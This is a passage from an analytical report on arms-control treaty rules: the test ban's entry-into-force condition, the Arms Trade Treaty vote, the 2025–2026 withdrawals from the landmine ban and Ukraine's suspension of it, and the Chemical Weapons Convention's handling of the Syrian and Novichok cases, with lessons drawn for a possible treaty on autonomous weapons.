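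Shah also called the rule coercive. This was a legal exaggeration, because India could stay out and have no obligations under the treaty. The rule did put political pressure on India, since other governments could blame India for the treaty's failure, but the pressure did not work. Under India's proposed rule, the treaty would have entered into force in the early 2000s. It would then have bound Britain and Russia but not India, which Britain and Russia had wanted to avoid.

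The treaty still lacks ratification by nine of the 44 states, seven of which voted to adopt it in 1996: China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. India voted against, and North Korea did not vote. A vote to adopt a treaty does not bind a government to it, and ratification depends on later events and on other states. IPS (1996) reported that Pakistan, which had hinted it might sign, told the Assembly it could not do so while India kept its nuclear option. In October 1999 the US Senate rejected the treaty, and a United Nations (1999) press release warned that this might put Russian and Chinese ratification in question. Russia ratified the following year but later withdrew its ratification, and China has never ratified.

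The states that have ratified the treaty cannot easily change the condition that keeps it from entering into force, because the amendment procedure becomes available only after entry into force. Article XIV lets them hold conferences on how to speed up ratification, but these too decide by consensus. The ratifying states could conclude a separate agreement to apply the treaty among themselves, but it would need its own round of ratifications and would not bind the nine.

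### The test ban in 2026

By late 2026, 188 states had signed the test ban treaty and 179 had ratified it, most recently Tonga in July. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the nine holdouts. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified, while India, North Korea and Pakistan have done neither. Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) explains that Russia wanted the same status as the United States, which had said during Trump's first term that it would not seek to ratify.

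Russia still has a signatory's duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose, but it needed only a domestic law and a notice to the UN to withdraw its ratification. Had the treaty been in force, Russia would have had to give six months' notice to leave it and explain which extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests.

The ban has nevertheless had some effect. States carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1996 and fewer than a dozen since. All the confirmed tests since the treaty opened for signature were by India, Pakistan and North Korea, the three listed states that never signed. The treaty does not explain all of the decline, because the United States had already stopped testing in 1992.

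That restraint is now less secure. On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would start testing its nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries, and he accused China and Russia of testing in secret. Both deny it. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) points out that Trump gave the order to the Department of War, although the Department of Energy is responsible for testing warheads. It was unclear whether he meant nuclear explosions or missile tests. In November 2026 Russia's envoy in Vienna said that Russia was keeping to its moratorium but would respond if the United States or anyone else tested (Vedomosti, *Постпред России пригрозил ответом в случае возобновления ядерных испытаний в США*, 2026). Neither the United States nor Russia had openly resumed nuclear explosions by then.

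In 2026 the United States accused China of setting off a very small nuclear explosion at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), calls the available seismic data inconclusive. Small tests are hard to detect, particularly if a state "decouples" the explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, which muffles the shock. Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, describes an American experiment that used ordinary explosives and was meant to make such tests easier to recognise.

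The treaty allows inspectors to visit a suspicious site at short notice, but only once it is in force. Its preparatory organisation has built more than 90% of the monitoring network and already operates it. As Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026) reports, about 250 experts from more than 60 countries took part in an exercise in Namibia in November to practise inspections they are not yet allowed to carry out. The ratification rule therefore delays the ban and also prevents the inspections that could confirm or refute an accusation. The United States uses such accusations to justify a return to testing.

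### The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013

The Arms Trade Treaty regulates exports of conventional weapons, from rifles to warships. A party may not authorise a transfer if it knows the weapons would be used for genocide or attacks on civilians, and it must assess other exports for the risk of serious violations of humanitarian or human rights law. A first UN conference, which required consensus, failed to agree on a text in July 2012. A second, under the same rule, met in New York from 18 to 28 March 2013.

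On 27 March the second conference's president, Peter Woolcott of Australia, submitted the final text in the United Nations' *Draft decision* (2013). Iran, North Korea and Syria formally objected. Some delegations argued that the text's broad support amounted to consensus despite the three objections, but others strongly disagreed, and Woolcott ruled that the conference could not adopt the treaty.

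Supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it on 2 April by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. Angola and Cape Verde later said they had meant to vote in favour, according to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2013). Arms Control Today's *UN General Assembly Adopts Arms Trade Treaty In Overwhelming Vote* gives the corrected count as 156 to 3, with 22 abstentions.

The three opponents had different reasons, summarised in the United Nations' *Overwhelming Majority of States in General Assembly Say ‘Yes’*. Iran wanted a ban on supplying arms to foreign occupiers, and Syria wanted a ban on supplying them to armed groups. North Korea objected to exporters judging importers' human rights records. China, India and Russia had not blocked consensus in March, but in the recorded vote they each had to take a position, and they abstained.

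The negotiators of the Arms Trade Treaty avoided the mistake made in the 1996 test ban, which cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it. The Arms Trade Treaty needed ratification by any 50 states, so Iran, North Korea and Syria could not delay it by staying out. It entered into force on 24 December 2014, less than 21 months after the vote.

States' votes were again a poor predictor of whether they would join. The United States voted for the treaty and signed it, then announced in 2019 that it would not ratify it. China abstained from the vote but joined in 2020. India, one of the world's largest arms importers, and Russia, one of the largest exporters, have not joined.

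### Amending the Arms Trade Treaty

The treaty also does not let a single state veto later changes. Under Article 20, printed in the Irish Treaty Series' *The Arms Trade Treaty* (2014), parties could first propose amendments in December 2020, six years after the treaty entered into force. Since then, their conference may consider proposals only every three years. If the treaty had 100 parties and 80 of them voted yes or no on a proposal, the procedure would work as follows.

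| Step | Rule | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Any party may submit one, and the secretariat must circulate it at least 180 days before the conference | 1 party |
| Agreement to consider it | A majority of all parties must support this within 120 days of circulation | 51 parties |
| Adoption | Consensus or, if all efforts at consensus fail, three-quarters of the parties voting yes or no | 60 votes |
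| Entry into force | 90 days after acceptance by a majority of the number of parties at the time of adoption | 51 acceptances |
| Who is bound | Only parties that accept the amendment | 51 at first |

In this example, the amendment could pass even if twenty parties voted against it. A violator could still keep to the old text, as under the Vienna Convention's default rules, but Article 20 lets the other parties agree on a better one despite its objection.

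The parties do not appear to have adopted any amendment yet, so nobody knows how readily they would vote on one. Their ordinary rules of procedure let them decide matters of substance by a two-thirds majority if consensus fails, but they may be reluctant to vote, because states that have adopted a treaty by vote often return to consensus when they run it. The three-year interval would also be a drawback for autonomous weapons, because if a new kind of weapon appeared just after one conference, the parties would have to wait almost three years to adopt an amendment and longer for it to enter into force.

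### Using the method for autonomous weapons

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons would probably have enough votes in the General Assembly, where 163 states backed negotiations in October 2026 and five opposed them. If the same number of states voted yes or no on a treaty, a two-thirds majority would be 112. But supporters lack a finished text. In 1996 and 2013 the Assembly adopted treaties that nearly every negotiating state had already accepted, whereas the experts in Geneva have agreed only on non-binding elements. Russia or the United States could foresee a move to the Assembly and keep the experts from ever completing a draft suitable for a treaty.

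If the group completes a text and a state blocks it in 2028, the General Assembly could adopt it within weeks. It would then be a separate treaty, not a protocol to the CCW, so its drafters would have to copy any CCW provisions they wanted to keep, such as those on wars in which some of the states fighting have not joined the treaty.

The Assembly could also organise the negotiations itself, as it did for the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The resolution convening that conference set no special decision rule, so the Assembly's own rules applied and states could vote from the start. The conference adopted the treaty by 122 votes to 1, with 1 abstention. No state with nuclear weapons took part or has joined the treaty since.

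The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is a closer parallel to a treaty on autonomous weapons, because the states that had the weapons opposed it. The five recognised nuclear powers wanted the test ban adopted in 1996, and the three states that objected to the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013 were not among the leading arms exporters. The objectors to a treaty on autonomous weapons include Russia and the United States, and a General Assembly vote would give them no new reason to join. China's accession to the Arms Trade Treaty shows that a doubtful state can change its mind, but China had abstained in the vote on that treaty rather than voting against it.

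A vote would still make governments that have relied on Russia's objections declare their own positions, and it would give willing states a treaty to join. Some of those states may ask that the treaty take effect only after the major military powers ratify it, for the same reason that Britain, China and Russia insisted on the list of 44. The 1967 treaty banning nuclear weapons in Latin America has a better solution. It also set demanding conditions for entry into force, including ratification by every state in the region, but it let each state waive them for itself. Brazil and Chile waived them only in 1994, when the treaty had been in force among most of their neighbours for more than twenty years.

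## The European withdrawals from the landmine ban, 2025 and 2026

Between December 2025 and February 2026, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland became the first states to leave the Ottawa treaty, the 1997 ban on antipersonnel mines. All five border Russia, which never joined the treaty and has laid mines across much of Ukraine. Ukraine is a party, but a party cannot leave during a war, so in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty. Most of the earlier cases concerned states that refused to join a treaty, but here members gave up a ban because a neighbour had not joined it.

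### The departures

Lithuania had already become the first state to leave the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. It gave notice in September 2024, and its withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025. Lithuania owned no cluster munitions, but its government did not want to rule out a weapon that Russia was using in Ukraine. Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland had never joined the ban.

On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the landmine ban too. According to Baltic Sentinel's *Baltic states and Poland withdraw from Ottawa Treaty on anti-personnel mines*, they said the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly and they had to consider every measure to strengthen deterrence. Finland decided about two weeks later.

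| State | Notice to the United Nations | Departure took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

By late November 2026 no other state had followed. Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga had joined, according to Human Rights Watch.

A state leaving the treaty must explain its reasons in full. In its notice, Estonia cited "exceptional circumstances" and blamed Russia's war against Ukraine. Delval and Rogers (2026) quote the notice in *Legality and Reality*, a brief for an Estonian think tank. Finland also cited growing security threats, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ban lifted*. Delval and Rogers think the governments announced their plans publicly to deter Russia and complicate its planning.

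The ministers had named Belarus alongside Russia, but Belarus is a party to the Ottawa treaty. It must still never use antipersonnel mines, even though the five states may now lay them against it.

Poland has the largest plans. It intends to buy almost 15 million antipersonnel mines from Polish manufacturers, starting in 2026, according to The National. Prime Minister Donald Tusk said Poland would be able to mine its eastern border within 48 hours if a threat arose, according to Mail.ru's *СМИ: Польша может заминировать границы с Россией и Белоруссией*, which cites Reuters. Finland plans to begin producing a million mines in 2028. Lithuania has begun talks with Poland and Ukraine about making mines, according to Portal Obronny's *Miny przeciwpiechotne zabijają coraz więcej osób. Polska wycofała się z kluczowego traktatu*. The three Baltic states are building a joint defensive belt up to 50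 kilometres deep, but they intend to lay antipersonnel mines there only if fighting begins.

Norway, the only other NATO member with a land border with Russia, has stayed in the treaty. Practice Source's *Ukraine Symposium* notes that Norway signalled its continued commitment while the others were leaving. A border with Russia therefore did not make withdrawal inevitable, although Norway's is short, remote and much easier to defend than Poland's or Finland's.

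### Why threatened parties had no middle course

The drafters of the Ottawa treaty closed most of the routes by which a party could loosen the ban for itself.

| What a threatened party might want to do | Rule in the Ottawa treaty |
|---|---|
| Exempt wars against non-parties from its promise | Article 19 forbids all reservations |
| Set the ban aside while an enemy uses mines | No article provides for suspension, and Article 1 prohibits use "under any circumstances" |
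| Keep a stock in case of attack | Article 4 requires destruction within four years, apart from a small number for training |
| Leave during a war | Article 20 delays the departure until the war ends |
| Leave in peacetime | Article 20 permits it six months after notice |

The treaty did not let a government keep the ban in general but mine its border in an emergency. The government had to either accept a total ban or leave, and it had to choose before a war. If Russia had attacked Estonia in November 2025, five months after Estonia gave notice of withdrawal, Estonia would have remained bound until the war ended. Delval and Rogers conclude that the five states, having seen Ukraine's position, left while they still lawfully could.

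The wartime rule applies to any armed conflict, so a party that has been fighting rebels on its own territory for decades cannot leave either, even if it wants to leave because it fears a foreign army.

Amending the treaty was another option in theory. Under Article 13, any party may propose an amendment, and the UN Secretary-General then asks the others whether they want a conference. With 162 parties, 82 would have to support holding one within 30 days. Adopting the amendment would require the support of two-thirds of the parties present and voting, or 108 if all of them took part. It would enter into force once 82 parties had accepted it, and only for those parties.

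No party appears to have proposed an amendment in response to Russia's mines. The five departing states and Ukraine would have needed support from more than seventy others, which they were unlikely to get. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) counted at least 22 parties that had expressed deep concern about the withdrawals. Leaving took six months, whereas the much less controversial 2001 amendment to the CCW took more than two years to enter into force.

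Even a successful amendment would have left a legal problem, because it is harder to loosen a total ban than to tighten one. Suppose 100 parties accepted an amendment that let threatened states keep mines, and 62 refused. A threatened state that accepted it would still owe the original ban to the 62. Keeping any mines would break that obligation, so the state would have to obey the original ban until every party accepted the amendment. By contrast, a state that agrees to a tighter ban must change what its army owns even if it has made that promise to only one other state.

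### Ukraine's suspension

Ukraine joined the treaty in 2006 with one of the world's largest stocks of antipersonnel mines and had not destroyed all of them when Russia invaded in 2022. On 29 June 2025 President Zelenskyy signed a decree on leaving the treaty. Since a withdrawal could not take effect during the war, parliament voted for a suspension instead. Bereziuk reports in *Ukraine will suspend participation in the Convention* that 299 deputies supported the suspension, which was to last until Russia's aggression completely stopped.

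Ukraine's notice to the United Nations, reproduced in the United Nations' *Ukraine* (2025), is a single sentence dated 18 July. It announces a suspension from 17 July "in accordance with the provisions" of the Vienna Convention but does not name an article. Human Rights Watch's *Ukraine suspends vital Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) reports that the Ukrainian law cited Article 62, on fundamental change of circumstances.

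Ukraine's foreign ministry had given its reasons in June. It said that the present circumstances did not exist when Ukraine signed and ratified the treaty, that nobody could have foreseen them, and that the treaty had put Ukraine in an unjust position by limiting its ability to defend itself (Petrenko, 2025, *Ukraine's Foreign Ministry explains withdrawal from Ottawa Convention*).

Critics answered that the outbreak of war cannot justify suspending a treaty on weapons of war. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty Suspension* (2025) argued that Article 62 does not apply to armed conflict and that the treaty's words "under any circumstances" rule out a wartime suspension. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) added that a suspension could amount to a reservation, which the treaty forbids.

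Robert Kolb, writing for the Lieber Institute, takes Ukraine's case more seriously. He thinks Ukraine may have joined the treaty on the unspoken condition that it would not have to fight at a disadvantage against a non-party willing to use mines, but he is quite unsure that Article 62 applies. He also thinks a state that may withdraw may take the milder step of suspending, but only on the terms that govern withdrawal. Ukraine's suspension would therefore begin when the war ended and Ukraine no longer needed it.

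Article 20 seems to be the main obstacle to Ukraine's argument. Its drafters considered a party that wanted to be free of the ban during a war, and decided it would have to wait until the war ended. Ukraine may not have foreseen this invasion, but it had accepted a rule written for parties in its position.

Ukraine also did not give the three months' notice that the Vienna Convention normally requires. It announced the suspension a day after it had begun. Responsible Statecraft reported that the UN disarmament office wrote on 29 July that the parties would have to settle any dispute among themselves. Austria, Belgium and Switzerland objected on 17 October, one day before the three months ended. Norway followed on 20 October and Colombia in December, and Ireland sent its objection directly to Ukraine. Switzerland condemned Russia's invasion and its use of mines but told Ukraine that the suspension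 had no legal effect.

The parties took up the matter at their annual meeting in Geneva from 1 to 5 December 2025, which Ukraine did not attend. According to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Final report*, the parties affirmed that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation". They called on Ukraine, "as a State Party", to stay engaged and invited it to a cooperative dialogue. They were milder toward the five departing states, which were all still parties and took part in the meeting. They noted these states' decisions "with regret" but acknowledged that they were exercising a right under Article 20.

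The December decision did not condemn or punish Ukraine. According to Responsible Statecraft, the treaty's defenders wanted above all to prevent a precedent that other states could use, and they achieved that on paper. Any party that now announces a suspension will do so against the stated view of the others. Delval and Rogers write that parties could try to bring legal proceedings against Ukraine, but they would first have to establish that each party owes its obligations to all the others, which would allow a state to complain without being a victim itself.

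Ukraine defended its suspension of the convention in April 2026. Its foreign ministry spokesman, Heorhii Tykhyi, cited the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, according to LB.ua's *МЗС пояснило відмову від зобовязань України за Оттавською конвенцією* (2026). He said the issue was not reciprocity but protecting people "here and now", and that the five withdrawals showed Ukraine was not alone. The Charter does not settle whether the suspension is justified, because rules on weapons limit defenders as well as aggressors. The suspension was still in place when the parties gathered for their next meeting on 30 November 2026.

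### Does one-sided restraint favour the aggressor?

Ukraine's foreign ministry says Russia's mass use of antipersonnel mines has created "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor" (quoted in Global Rift, *The Ottawa Treaty at 29*, 2026). An army that obeys the ban has to cross its enemy's minefields but cannot lay its own. The invader can defend the land it takes with fewer soldiers, and its infantry can advance with less fear of mines.

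Delval and Rogers cite Ukraine's 2023 offensive in support of the argument. Russia had built a fortified line of more than 800 kilometres with dense minefields. The minefields slowed the attackers, exposed them to artillery and drones, and played a significant part in the offensive's failure. Mines also wear down an attacking force by wounding soldiers, whom others must carry away, and by frightening the rest.

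This evidence is good support for the value of mines to a defender but weaker support for leaving the treaty. Delval and Rogers discuss antipersonnel and antivehicle mines together, but the Ottawa treaty has never banned antivehicle mines. It also allows explosive charges that a soldier sets off by remote control. The Russian minefields of 2023 would have been just as hard to cross if Ukraine had laid millions of its own mines. The case for the five states' withdrawal depends on how much antipersonnel mines add to everything else a defender may lawfully use.

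Antipersonnel mines probably strengthen a defence that already has antivehicle mines, which do little against soldiers on foot. In November 2024 the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, justified sending antipersonnel mines to Ukraine by saying that Russian soldiers were increasingly advancing on foot ahead of their vehicles. Antipersonnel mines also make it slower and more dangerous for enemy engineers to remove antivehicle mines by hand.

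Opponents of the withdrawals think leaving the ban brings little benefit. Humanity & Inclusion's *Ukraine announces departure from Ottawa Treaty* (2025) cites many reports that antipersonnel mines are no longer effective in modern war. According to Portal Obronny, Adam Ploszka of Amnesty International said nobody had presented data during Poland's withdrawal showing that these mines had stopped Russian forces in Ukraine. He is right to expect evidence from a government that plans to buy 15 million of them, but a lack of published data does not show that the mines failed.

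At the November 2026 meeting, Croatia's interior minister, Davor Božinović, replied that minefields had not decided the operations of 1995, in which Croatian forces retook most of the territory held by Serb rebels. Dalmacija Danas' *Hrvatska nakon gotovo 30 godina završila razminiranje* reports that he said he understood the security concerns of the states that had left. The 1995 operations show that a strong attacker can overcome mines, but they lasted days and met a much weaker opponent than Ukraine faced in 2023.

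Croatia's experience is more persuasive evidence of what happens after a war. It spent almost thirty years and more than €1.2 billion clearing its known minefields, removing over 63,000 antipersonnel mines. Mines have killed or injured more than 600 people there since 1996. Poland alone plans to buy more than 200 times as many mines as Croatia removed, though it may never lay most of them. According to Global Rift, Ukrainian authorities suspected contamination across about 132,000 square kilometres in February 2026, more than a fifth of the country.

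Worldwide, civilians made up 84% of the people killed or injured by mines and other explosive remnants in 2025. The figure covers many kinds of explosive, often in countries where armies and rebels keep no maps. Minefields that a NATO army fenced, recorded and later cleared would do less harm. Self-destructing mines would reduce the harm further, although Delval and Rogers concede that some always fail. The five states would lay the mines on their own territory, so most of the civilians at risk would be their own citizens, which gives their governments a reason to be careful.

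The five states, like Russia, are also still bound by the detectability and self-destruction rules of the CCW's amended mine protocol. When they left the Ottawa treaty, which Russia had refused to join, they were left with rules that Russia has accepted but often ignored.

The remaining objection, which campaign groups raised in Human Rights Watch's *Joint civil society statement on Ukraine's unlawful suspension of the mine ban* (2025), is that allowing one state to suspend its obligations could weaken respect for any agreement on the conduct of war. Abramson's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) describes the five exits as the most from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. Lithuania left two treaties within a year, which suggests that leaving becomes easier once a government has done it. However, no state outside Russia's neighbourhood has used the withdrawals to justify leaving, and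 Lebanon joined the Ottawa treaty during a conflict of its own.

A lawful withdrawal probably does less damage of this kind than an unlawful suspension. Every party knew when it joined that others could leave with six months' notice, and the treaty works as before for those that remain. If a party could suspend the ban whenever a war made it inconvenient, the promise never to use mines would mean little, since armies use them mainly in wars.

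### Would a release clause have kept them in?

The treaty could have included a clause releasing parties from the ban when a non-party used mines against them, much as reservations to the 1925 Geneva Protocol did for gas. Ukraine could have relied on such a clause from the first weeks of the invasion, without claiming a suspension that the other parties reject. It would still have been bound by the ban toward every other state, and the clause could have limited it to using self-destructing mines on its own territory.

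A right to use mines after an attack would have helped the other five much less, because it is of little use to a state that has no mines. Finland destroyed about a million antipersonnel mines by 2015 to comply with the ban. It plans to start replacing them in 2028, more than two years after giving notice of withdrawal. If Finland had waited for a Russian attack to release it from the ban, the first mines might have arrived after the war was decided.

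To keep Finland and Poland in the treaty, the clause would have had to let parties produce and stockpile mines in peacetime if a neighbour outside the treaty had them. Such a clause would have been closer to the escalator clause of 1936, and it would have covered many more states than Russia's neighbours. Canada and Mexico border the United States, a non-party with a large stock, and many parties in Asia border China, India, Myanmar or Pakistan. If each of these states could judge the threat for itself, the ban would have bound it only until mines seemed useful, and governments with no serious enemy would have done without mines anyway.

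The drafters therefore had a real choice, and the membership figures support the one they made. No state left the treaty for more than 25 years, and it has since lost five, about 3% of its membership. But these figures overstate the treaty's success, because the states that left are among those most likely to need mines, and a ban matters most for such states. Kolb adds that strict rules on leaving may discourage states from joining, though nobody can measure this effect yet.

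The wartime rule in Article 20 may also have worked against its purpose. It is meant to keep a party from abandoning the ban when fighting starts, and legally it does, but it also gave Russia's neighbours a reason to leave early. Shortening the delay before a withdrawal takes effect would have removed only some of that pressure, because these countries would still have needed years of peacetime production to build up their stocks.

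Autonomous weapons differ from mines on this point. A party could lawfully own remotely operated drones and make some of them autonomous by changing their software, perhaps within days of an attack. A narrow wartime release from the ban might then be enough to reassure a threatened state, but every party would have a reason to write and test the software in advance.

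## The Chemical Weapons Convention after the Syrian and Novichok attacks

No state has left the Chemical Weapons Convention, but two of its parties, Syria and Russia, have been accused of using the weapons it bans. Investigators found that Syrian forces had attacked towns with sarin and chlorine, and Britain blames Russia for poisoning people in England with a Novichok nerve agent. Since 2018 the other parties have added Novichok agents to the convention's lists, given its inspectors the power to name attackers, and taken away Syria's vote for five years. They did this without amending the convention's articles, because any single party could have stopped an amendment.

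The convention has 193 parties and a permanent body to enforce it, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. All the parties meet there every year as the Conference of the States Parties and elect a 41-member Executive Council. A professional staff under a Director-General carries out the inspections.

### Two ways of changing the text

Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention sets out two procedures for changing the treaty. For a full amendment, at least a third of the parties (65 of the present 193) must support holding a special conference. At the conference, a majority of all the parties (97) must vote in favour and none may vote against. Every state that voted in favour must then ratify the amendment. The amendment binds all 193 parties, including those that abstained or stayed away, thirty days after the last of these states ratifies it.

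The drafters thus avoided the mixture of old and new texts that the Vienna Convention's default rules produce, but they gave every violator a veto. They also let any state that votes for an amendment delay it by not ratifying. An amendment with 97 supporters and 96 abstentions would therefore be easier to bring into force than one that all 193 parties supported. The parties have never amended the articles.

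The annex procedure covers purely administrative or technical changes and any change to the Annex on Chemicals, which lists the substances subject to declaration and inspection. The Director-General evaluates the proposal, and the Executive Council recommends that the parties adopt or reject it. If no party objects within 90 days, the recommendation stands. If one does, the next Conference decides. It seeks consensus first, but if there is none after a 24-hour delay, it can decide by a two-thirds majority of the states voting yes or no. An approved change normally takes effect after 180 days and binds every party, including those that voted against it.

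The Conference also decides whether a disputed proposal qualifies for this procedure, so a majority could abuse it by calling a political change technical. The drafters prevented this for challenge inspections, which one party can demand on another's territory at short notice, by requiring a full amendment to change the rules on them.

### Adding Novichok agents to the lists

The Soviet Union developed the Novichok nerve agents during the Cold War. On 4 March 2018 an attacker used one in Salisbury, England, against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain. Skripal and his daughter survived, but a second exposure in nearby Amesbury on 30 June killed Dawn Sturgess. Britain asked the OPCW for help, and laboratory analysis confirmed the chemical's identity. It was not on the convention's lists.

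The poisoning was illegal anyway, because the convention prohibits the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, whether or not it appears in the convention's schedules. Listing a chemical adds controls on making and keeping it. Schedule 1, the strictest list, is for chemicals with little or no peaceful use. A party may hold no more than one tonne of these chemicals in total, and only for purposes such as medical research and protection against chemical weapons. It must also declare its production sites and open them to inspectors.

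Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two families of Novichok agents to Schedule 1. Six weeks later, Russia proposed adding five groups of chemicals. AFP's *Watchdog bans UK attack poison in historic first* (2019) reports that these groups included several Novichok-type chemicals that Russia said the United States had developed. The dates come mainly from the two decisions that ended the process, OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) and OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019).

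| Step | Western proposal | Russian proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | 16 October 2018 | 29 November 2018 |
| Director-General's evaluation | 14 December 2018 | 29 January 2019 |
| Executive Council meeting | 14 January 2019 (recommended adoption) | 25 February 2019 |
| Objection within 90 days | Yes | Yes |
| Revision | None | 24 September 2019 |
| Adoption by the Conference | 27 November 2019 | 27 November 2019 |
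| Entry into force | 7 June 2020 | 7 June 2020 |

The decisions do not name the parties that objected, but Kimball, in *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*, reports that Russia initially opposed the Western proposal. The four sponsors held consultations in mid-2019, with OPCW staff taking part, and in September Russia dropped the fifth group of chemicals from its list. According to McLeish, in *Chemical arms control and disarmament*, this allowed many states to support both proposals. The Conference adopted them together by consensus, to spontaneous applause. Without an objection, the Western proposal could have taken effect in about October 2019, so the dispute delayed it by roughly eight months.

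Russia could delay the change but probably could not have prevented it. Two days later, the same Conference voted 106 to 19 to approve a budget that Russia opposed. That was far more than a two-thirds majority, and a vote on Novichok agents might well have gone the same way. By negotiating, Russia also got chemicals that it had proposed added to the list.

Russia also did not have to admit anything. The decision on the Western proposal mentioned Salisbury and the laboratory results but did not identify who had carried out the attack. Russia denied involvement and said it had destroyed all its chemical weapons, so it would have had trouble explaining why it wanted to keep Novichok agents off the list. Agreement would have been much harder if the proposal had included a finding of guilt or new powers to inspect Russian laboratories.

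The listing did not end attacks with such chemicals. In August 2020, two months after it took effect, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill from another nerve agent. OPCW laboratories found that it was structurally similar to the newly listed chemicals but not on the list itself. A list of specific substances will always leave out some variants, and the convention prohibits these only because it also contains a general ban.

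### Resolution 2118 and Syria's accession

Syria was not a party to the Chemical Weapons Convention when rockets carrying sarin hit Ghouta, near Damascus, on 21 August 2013. Al Jazeera puts the reported death toll at more than 1,400. The United States threatened air strikes, then agreed with Russia that Syria would join the convention and give up its chemical weapons. Syria acceded in September, and the convention entered into force for it on 14 October.

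The convention alone would have been too slow and too restrictive for this plan. On 27 September the Executive Council set Syria a deadline of mid-2014, and the UN Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 2118, which made the plan binding on Syria. Syria could not destroy the whole stockpile itself during a civil war, but the convention forbids parties to acquire chemical weapons or transfer them to anyone, even for destruction abroad. The resolution authorised UN members to acquire, transport and destroy the weapons despite this ban, because obligations under the UN Charter take priority over those under other treaties (OPCW, *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons*, 2025).

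The Security Council thus made an exception to the convention within weeks, without changing its text. By the end of June 2014, an international mission had shipped about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals out of Syria. But this depended on Russia not vetoing the resolution and on an American threat of force. Removing the whole arsenal also required an honest declaration, which Syria did not make. The Associated Press's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026) reports that Syria declared 26 locations and that the OPCW has reason to suspect about 100 more.

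Syrian forces kept using chlorine and sarin. The Security Council had said in resolution 2118 that it would impose measures if Syria did not comply, but Russia and China vetoed the sanctions that Western states proposed in February 2017.

### The power to name attackers

The OPCW's fact-finding mission in Syria could establish whether chemical weapons had been used, but not who had used them. From 2015, a joint UN-OPCW investigation did identify attackers, and it blamed the Syrian government for several attacks. The investigation worked under a Security Council mandate, and Russia vetoed an extension in November 2017.

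Britain and its allies then took the matter to the OPCW, where Russia has no veto. At a special session on 27 June 2018, the Conference voted 82 to 24 to have the staff identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The decision also let the Director-General help any party investigating an attack on its own territory to identify the perpetrators.

The staff set up an Investigation and Identification Team, which in 2019 chose nine attacks to examine. According to McLeish, donors covered the team's additional costs of €1.3 million, and the team stored its evidence on computers with no outside connection. All nine attacks took place before the parties created the team, the last in April 2018, so the prospect of being named by it could not have deterred the attackers.

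### Was the 2018 decision an unlawful amendment?

Russia refused to accept the decision. McLeish quotes its ambassador telling the Executive Council in July 2019 that the decision was illegitimate, violated the prerogatives of the Security Council and went "far beyond the framework of the Convention". If Russia was right, the parties had given the OPCW a new function without using the amendment procedure in Article XV, under which Russia could have blocked the change by voting against it. Iran complained that the decision had diverted the organisation from its technical work, and Syria objected that it broke with the tradition of consensus.

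The American ambassador, Kenneth Ward, replied that the decision was valid and that Russia and China were refusing to support its implementation. The convention gives good support for the decision's validity. Under Article VIII, the Conference may take decisions on any question within the convention's scope and must review compliance. The annex on inspections requires teams that investigate an alleged attack to report any information that might identify the origin of the weapon. Under Article XII, the Conference must bring especially grave cases to the Security Council together with its "conclusions", which would make little sense if only the Security Council could reach conclusions.

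Russia's objection still has some force. Running a permanent team that assigns blame for attacks years later is a bigger task than reporting clues found in a sample, and a state that joined in the 1990s might not have expected it. A two-thirds majority should not be able to give the organisation any new function just by labelling it compliance. But the 2018 decision concerned how the organisation establishes whether a party has broken its existing promises, which the convention had already made the organisation's business. The decision did not give the parties new duties or change what counts as a violation. Syria's point about consensus is weaker, because the convention expressly provides for voting when consensus fails.

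The parties used a decision in a similar way in December 2021, on chemicals that act on the central nervous system. The convention lets police use some toxic chemicals, and governments disagreed about whether this included knockout agents released as an aerosol. The Conference decided that such use is inconsistent with law enforcement. The Trench's *OPCW*, an account of the meeting, quotes the view that the decision created no obligations and only identified a common understanding. This reading makes the decision easier to defend legally, but a state that voted against it can say it never shared the understanding.

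### The suspension of Syria's rights

The team's first report, in April 2020, covered three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. The team found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin in two of them and chlorine on a hospital in the third.

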